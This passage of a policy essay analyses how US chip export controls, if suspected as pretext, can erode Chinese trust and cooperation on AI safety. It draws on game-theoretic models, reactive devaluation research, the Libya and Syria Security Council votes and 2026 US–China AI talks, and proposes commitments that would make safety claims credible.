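Chinese officials can't tell from the chip controls alone whether Washington wants to win the AI race or wants time to be careful, but they still have to decide whether to cooperate on AI safety. If they think the safety justification is a pretext, they may refuse agreements that would protect both countries. Such a refusal would count against a control even on Scanlon's view, because it would be one of the control's likely harms.

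### How a control can lower trust

In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd defines a trustworthy state as one that would rather return another state's cooperation than exploit it. Trusting a state means thinking it probably has that preference. A trustworthy state can be entirely selfish, as long as it does better by its own standards when both sides cooperate than when it exploits the other.

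Suppose the United States and a rival must each decide whether to hold back their most dangerous AI work. The table shows the rival's payoffs.

| | United States holds back | United States races |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Rival races** | 2 | 1 |

The rival likes mutual restraint best, but it would rather race than be the only one holding back. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Suppose the rival's payoff is 3 if both sides hold back, 2 if only the rival races, 1 if both race, and 0 if only the rival holds back. Suppose also that a trustworthy United States would hold back and an advantage-seeking one would race. If *p* is the probability that the United States is trustworthy, the rival's expected payoff is 3*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing. It should hold back only if *p* is at least one half.

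Say the rival starts with *p*, its probability that the United States is trustworthy, at 0.6, and the United States then imposes a chip control. The rival thinks an advantage-seeking state would do this with probability 0.9 and a trustworthy one with probability 0.5, since a trustworthy state might sincerely fear what others would do with the chips. By Bayes' theorem, *p* falls to (0.6 × 0.5) ÷ (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9), or about 0.45. Holding back is now worth about 1.36 to the rival and racing about 1.45, so it races, even though it would still prefer mutual restraint and even if the United States was trustworthy all along.

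The control changes a rival's decision only if the rival started with moderate trust, between 0.5 and about 0.64. A rival with less trust was going to race anyway, and one with more would still hold back. But the control can also lead a trustworthy United States to race, because if it sees that it has lost the rival's trust, it will expect the rival to race.

A government that openly restricted chips to get ahead would also lose trust, perhaps more of it, so not all of the damage should be blamed on pretext. But a suspected pretext also makes later warnings less credible. Chinese officials who think Washington used safety as an excuse to hold back their industry will give less weight to its next warning, even if it is about an AI system that has escaped its operators.

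How much trust a state needs also depends on what it stands to lose. Suppose the two governments agree only to alert each other when an AI system gets out of control. If the other side never calls, the rival loses very little, so its payoff for being exploited might be 0.9 instead of 0. It should then cooperate if *p* is at least 1/11, or about 0.09. Distrust should therefore end ambitious agreements long before it ends hotlines.

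### Discounting a proposal because of who made it

The rival in Kydd's model weighs the evidence correctly, but real officials may not. They may think less of a proposal because an adversary made it, a tendency psychologists call "reactive devaluation."

*Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Lee Ross, 1995) describes the best-known experiments. In one, researchers asked people in the San Francisco area about a plan for deep cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons. When told the plan was President Reagan's, 90 per cent of respondents thought it was even-handed or good for the United States. That fell to 80 per cent when they were told it came from unnamed policy analysts, and to 44 per cent when they were told it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. *Reactive Devaluation of an "Israeli" vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Ifat Maoz and colleagues, 2002)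 found that Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli peace proposal lower when they believed Palestinians had written it.

Some of this discounting is reasonable. Gorbachev knew more about Soviet missiles than a pedestrian in California did, so his support for a plan was some evidence that it favoured his side. The participants also had nothing to negotiate, whereas a foreign ministry has staff who can work through a proposal line by line. Still, the experiments suggest that a safety proposal might be better received in Beijing if it came from a third country.

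American AI companies called for a global slowdown in September 2026, and the proposal was poorly received in China, according to *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, an NPR report published by KPBS. Lim and Kok (2026) point out in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that Dario Amodei's essay that month made the case for slowing down but also warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. Even unbiased Chinese readers could notice that a slowdown might preserve the American lead.

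### Libya and the Syria vetoes

The 2011 war in Libya is a test of whether a suspected pretext makes rivals less cooperative. That March, the UN Security Council authorised "all necessary measures" to protect Libyan civilians from Muammar Gaddafi's forces. Russia and China could have vetoed the resolution but abstained. Within weeks, the American, British and French leaders wrote that Gaddafi had to leave power, and NATO kept bombing until after rebels had overthrown him.

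That October, Russia and China vetoed a resolution condemning the Syrian government's violence against protesters, although the draft threatened only non-military measures. Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, said the Council couldn't consider Syria separately from events in Libya. China's ambassador put more weight on sovereignty and non-interference. When the two countries vetoed another draft in February 2012, Churkin complained that influential states had been calling for regime change in Syria from the beginning.

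The American ambassador, Susan Rice, called the comparison with Libya a "cheap ruse" by countries that would rather sell arms to Syria. Governments can use accusations of pretext to hide their own interests, and Rice had some grounds for suspecting this here. Russia was a major arms supplier to the Syrian government and had a naval facility on its coast. Russia and China had also jointly vetoed resolutions on Myanmar in 2007 and Zimbabwe in 2008, well before anyone could cite Libya.

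South Africa's votes are better evidence because it had less at stake in Syria. It had voted for the Libya resolution, but abstained on Syria in October 2011, saying that states had abused recent resolutions and gone far beyond their mandates. Four months later, it voted for the second Syria draft, which stated that nothing in it authorised military action. So the distrust was probably real, at least for South Africa, and the clearer limit on military action seems to have helped overcome it.

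Russia and China also continued some cooperation on Syria. In September 2013, both voted for a resolution that required Syria to give up its chemical weapons under international inspection. That task was narrow, and inspectors could check whether Syria had complied.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The events of 2026 are a more direct test, though a short one. Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue when they met in Beijing in May but didn't formalise it. On 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by training their own on those models' output. Twelve days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent then announced that the two countries had established the dialogue and that Washington had proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that threatened national security.

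Both governments confirmed the dialogue and an incident channel after Xi's visit to Washington later that month. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the dialogue "Super Intelligence" and Beijing calls it "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

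On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio was less encouraging the same day, saying there had been conversations at a technical level but there was nothing to announce (IANS, *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*, 2026).

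Washington issued its rule on rented computing on 16 November. The next day, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said the United States had repeatedly "overstretched the concept of national security" and was suppressing China's high-tech industries. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that he called the restrictions economic coercion. According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), China's commerce ministry said the restrictions departed from what the two leaders had agreed and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted.

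Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. Xi said their countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent then announced the two leaders' understanding on human control of military AI. On 24 November, China extended the suspension of its ban on mineral exports to the United States. The suspension had been due to end that week. In VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund said Beijing had extended a suspension but had not given up its export controls.

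There appears to be no public confirmation that the AI dialogue met in November as planned. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) said on 17 November that the governments hadn't announced a date. The Taiwanese outlet United Daily News reported that both sides had settled on 27 November and counted the September meeting between Bessent and He as the first round. The lack of confirmation isn't good evidence that the meeting was cancelled, since officials can meet privately or postpone for routine reasons.

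### Three ways to read China's restraint

The simplest reading is that suspicion does little harm to cooperation. Chinese and American officers held talks on maritime safety in Shanghai in the same week as the chip rule (Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026)). In The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, Zhao Minghao of Fudan University says Beijing is keeping the AI dispute from spilling over into the trade truce. The rule may also have left Beijing's trust in Washington unchanged, if Beijing already assumed that any American government would impose such controls whatever its intentions.

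But the AI talks were planned for less than two weeks after the rule, which is too soon to tell. Zhao adds that Beijing keeps a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington's next move goes further. The mineral extension lasts only two months. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, says China is being patient while Washington decides what to do, and could still act later.

A second reading is that suspicion did harm, but other factors, such as the leaders' rapport, masked it. According to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem as long as they were both in charge. Xi also wants stability before a party congress in 2027, and Beijing could take comfort from Trump's successful campaign to bring back Jensen Huang, a longstanding opponent of chip controls, as head of Nvidia.

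Zhou's remark that different American agencies have "different practices" suggests how officials in Beijing could distrust the rule and still trust the president, by blaming the agencies. Blaming them would be awkward for the AI dialogue, though, because Bessent's Treasury helped write the rule and, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, Bessent also set up the dialogue with He.

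China's push for chip self-reliance could also have masked the harm. Bessent told CNBC that China was ordering few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips. That may explain Beijing's calm about limits on buying chips, but not about limits on renting them. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that overseas rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. A Reuters report relayed by the Ukrainian outlet Fraza says the new restrictions could push the Chinese developer Z.AI's next main model into 2027. It also says that Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, expects to wait a year or more between major releases, instead of six months, if it loses all access to foreign computing. Since the rule seems likely to hurt China, rapport and political timing are better explanations for Beijing's restraint.

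On the third reading, cooperation survived, but distrust kept it shallow. The agreements do seem to need little trust. Nobody has said publicly who will staff the incident channel or what counts as an incident. VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included the understanding on military AI. China's foreign ministry mentioned human control of AI but no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

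This shallowness has other explanations. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, so he might not have signed a deeper agreement even if China had trusted him completely. The incident channel was also limited in September, before the November rule, although Beijing had by then faced chip controls for almost four years. President Biden and Xi likewise agreed in 2024 that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons, without adding a way to verify compliance.

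Distrust doesn't always prevent detailed agreements, either. The US and Chinese militaries have detailed rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft, and they review them every year. A captain can see when a foreign ship comes too close, but nobody in Beijing can see what an American company is training. The third reading fits the record best, but distrust probably hinders agreement most where cheating is hard to detect, and the US government's own dislike of binding limits may matter just as much.

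### What is known about Chinese views

There appears to be no survey of Chinese officials on whether they think American safety claims are a pretext. The closest evidence is NPR's interviews with Americans who attend "Track Two" talks, unofficial meetings between experts from both countries. Samm Sacks, who attended several of these talks in China in the summer of 2026, heard a sense of "shared vulnerability" to AI. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, said his Chinese counterparts see their country as an underdog but increasingly think AI is too important not to discuss. Sarah Beran, a former diplomat, said people on both sides fear being held back.

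These accounts come from Americans who spoke before the November rule and were describing Chinese people who chose to attend such meetings. Still, the accounts suggest that Chinese experts can take the danger seriously while resenting the controls. NPR also reports that Washington talks about cyberattacks and loss of control, while Beijing is more concerned with the stability of its regime and making its own hardware.

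George Chen, of the American advisory firm The Asia Group, told Lim and Kok that China sees Washington's "zero sum" wish to widen the gap as the main problem. Guo similarly charged that Washington had overstretched national security, which implies that some security controls are legitimate but this one is not. Neither man said that Americans had made up the danger from AI. A Chinese official could believe that the control is a pretext and the danger is real, and would still have a reason to take a call from Washington about an escaped AI system.

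Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University makes much the same point about the alert system. He says it requires the two sides only to recognise vulnerabilities they share, not to trust each other first.

### Controls as leverage

Supporters of chip controls can reply that this focus on trust misses how rivals come to agree. In their view, China will accept limits on dangerous AI only if it loses something by refusing, such as access to the best chips.

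Pressure has sometimes led governments to make concessions. Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons after the United States threatened air strikes. China's export controls on minerals helped push Washington to back down in the 2025 trade war, though the result was a trade truce, not a safety agreement.

The assurance game shows when the argument works. Suppose the control lowers the rival's payoff by 0.5, and a trustworthy United States will lift it if the rival holds back, while an advantage-seeker will keep it whatever the rival does. The rival now expects 3*p* − 0.5(1 − *p*) from holding back and 1.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) from racing, so it should hold back if *p* is at least 0.4. Its trust has fallen to 0.45, which is still enough. With its original trust of 0.6, though, the rival would have held back without any control, so the leverage has only made up for the lost trust. To win over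 a rival that would otherwise have raced, the control must lower its payoff further. If the reduction were 1, the trust needed would fall to one third, and a rival that started at 0.48 would hold back.

If Washington would keep the control whatever the rival did, each of the rival's payoffs would fall by the same amount, and the rival would again need a trust of 0.5. So the control gives Washington leverage only if the rival believes that its own restraint would end the control. Jamieson Greer's statement that security controls were not negotiable reassures anyone who feared that Washington would give up safety in exchange for soybean purchases, but Washington can't use a control it will never negotiate to persuade China to accept anything.

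The United States could resolve this by refusing to trade a control for commercial concessions while offering to lift it in return for verified safety measures. But this leverage may not last, because every year of restrictions gives Chinese companies more reason to replace American chips. Once they have, lifting the control will be worth little to them.

### Commitments that a pretender would avoid

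Kydd thinks a state can rebuild trust through gestures that an untrustworthy state would be unwilling to make. One of his examples is Gorbachev, who announced in 1988 that he would cut Soviet forces by half a million troops without waiting for the West to do the same. A government planning to attack Western Europe would have been very reluctant to give up so many troops.

For chip controls, the closest equivalent is a limit that also binds American developers. Suppose the United States required its own companies to pass the same safety tests it wanted Chinese companies to pass, and delayed any model that failed. If a trustworthy state would do this with probability 0.6 and an advantage-seeker with probability 0.2, the rival's estimate of the probability that the United States is trustworthy would rise from 0.45 to about 0.71. The order of the steps also matters. The Baruch Plan, an American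 proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, would have let the United States keep its atomic bombs until controls on everyone else were in place. With safety tests, both countries could instead start on the same day.

An expiry date is easier to offer, but one that officials can extend at will does little to show that a control is really about safety, since a government using safety as a pretext could easily offer it too. China's suspension of its mineral ban has had expiry dates, and Beijing can use each one to bargain. Ending a control for any buyer that passed agreed inspections would be more convincing, because a government determined to keep its lead couldn't do so without risking that lead.

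Outside verification may reveal little about motives, but it reduces what a state loses by trusting the wrong partner. If inspectors would discover a secret training run early, the rival might get 0.5 instead of 0 when the other side cheats, and would then need a trust of only one third to cooperate. But inspectors might also learn trade or military secrets, which is a serious drawback for sincere governments too. Both sides could start with something less sensitive, such as counting the chips in declared data centres.

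In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), written after the invasion of Iraq, Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane proposed a bolder way to regulate wars against threats that aren't yet imminent. A state that wanted to start such a war would first have to make its case to other states and agree to an impartial review afterwards. If the review found that its claims had been false, it would face penalties, such as compensating those it had harmed. States that had blocked a justified intervention would also be held accountable.

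The same could apply to a chip control. Suppose a control based on a false safety claim would earn a country's companies $10 billion, and reviewers would expose the claim half the time. A penalty just over $20 billion would make the false claim unprofitable. A sincere government with a 5 per cent risk of losing the review would face an expected cost of a little over $1 billion. It might accept that cost to be believed, but a cautious government might decide not to act on a real danger that it couldn't yet prove.

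Claims that a review could settle are hard to find, because the absence of a catastrophe doesn't prove a safety concern right or wrong. A government would have to stake money on a more specific claim, such as that a certain model gives real help in designing a virus, or that a particular company diverted chips to China. It would also have to pay into a fund in advance, since no one could make the United States or China pay afterwards. The US government says diversion is one of its main reasons for the November rule, so it could begin by letting reviewers from a country that both sides trust examine a few suspected cases, if China agreed to open its companies' records.
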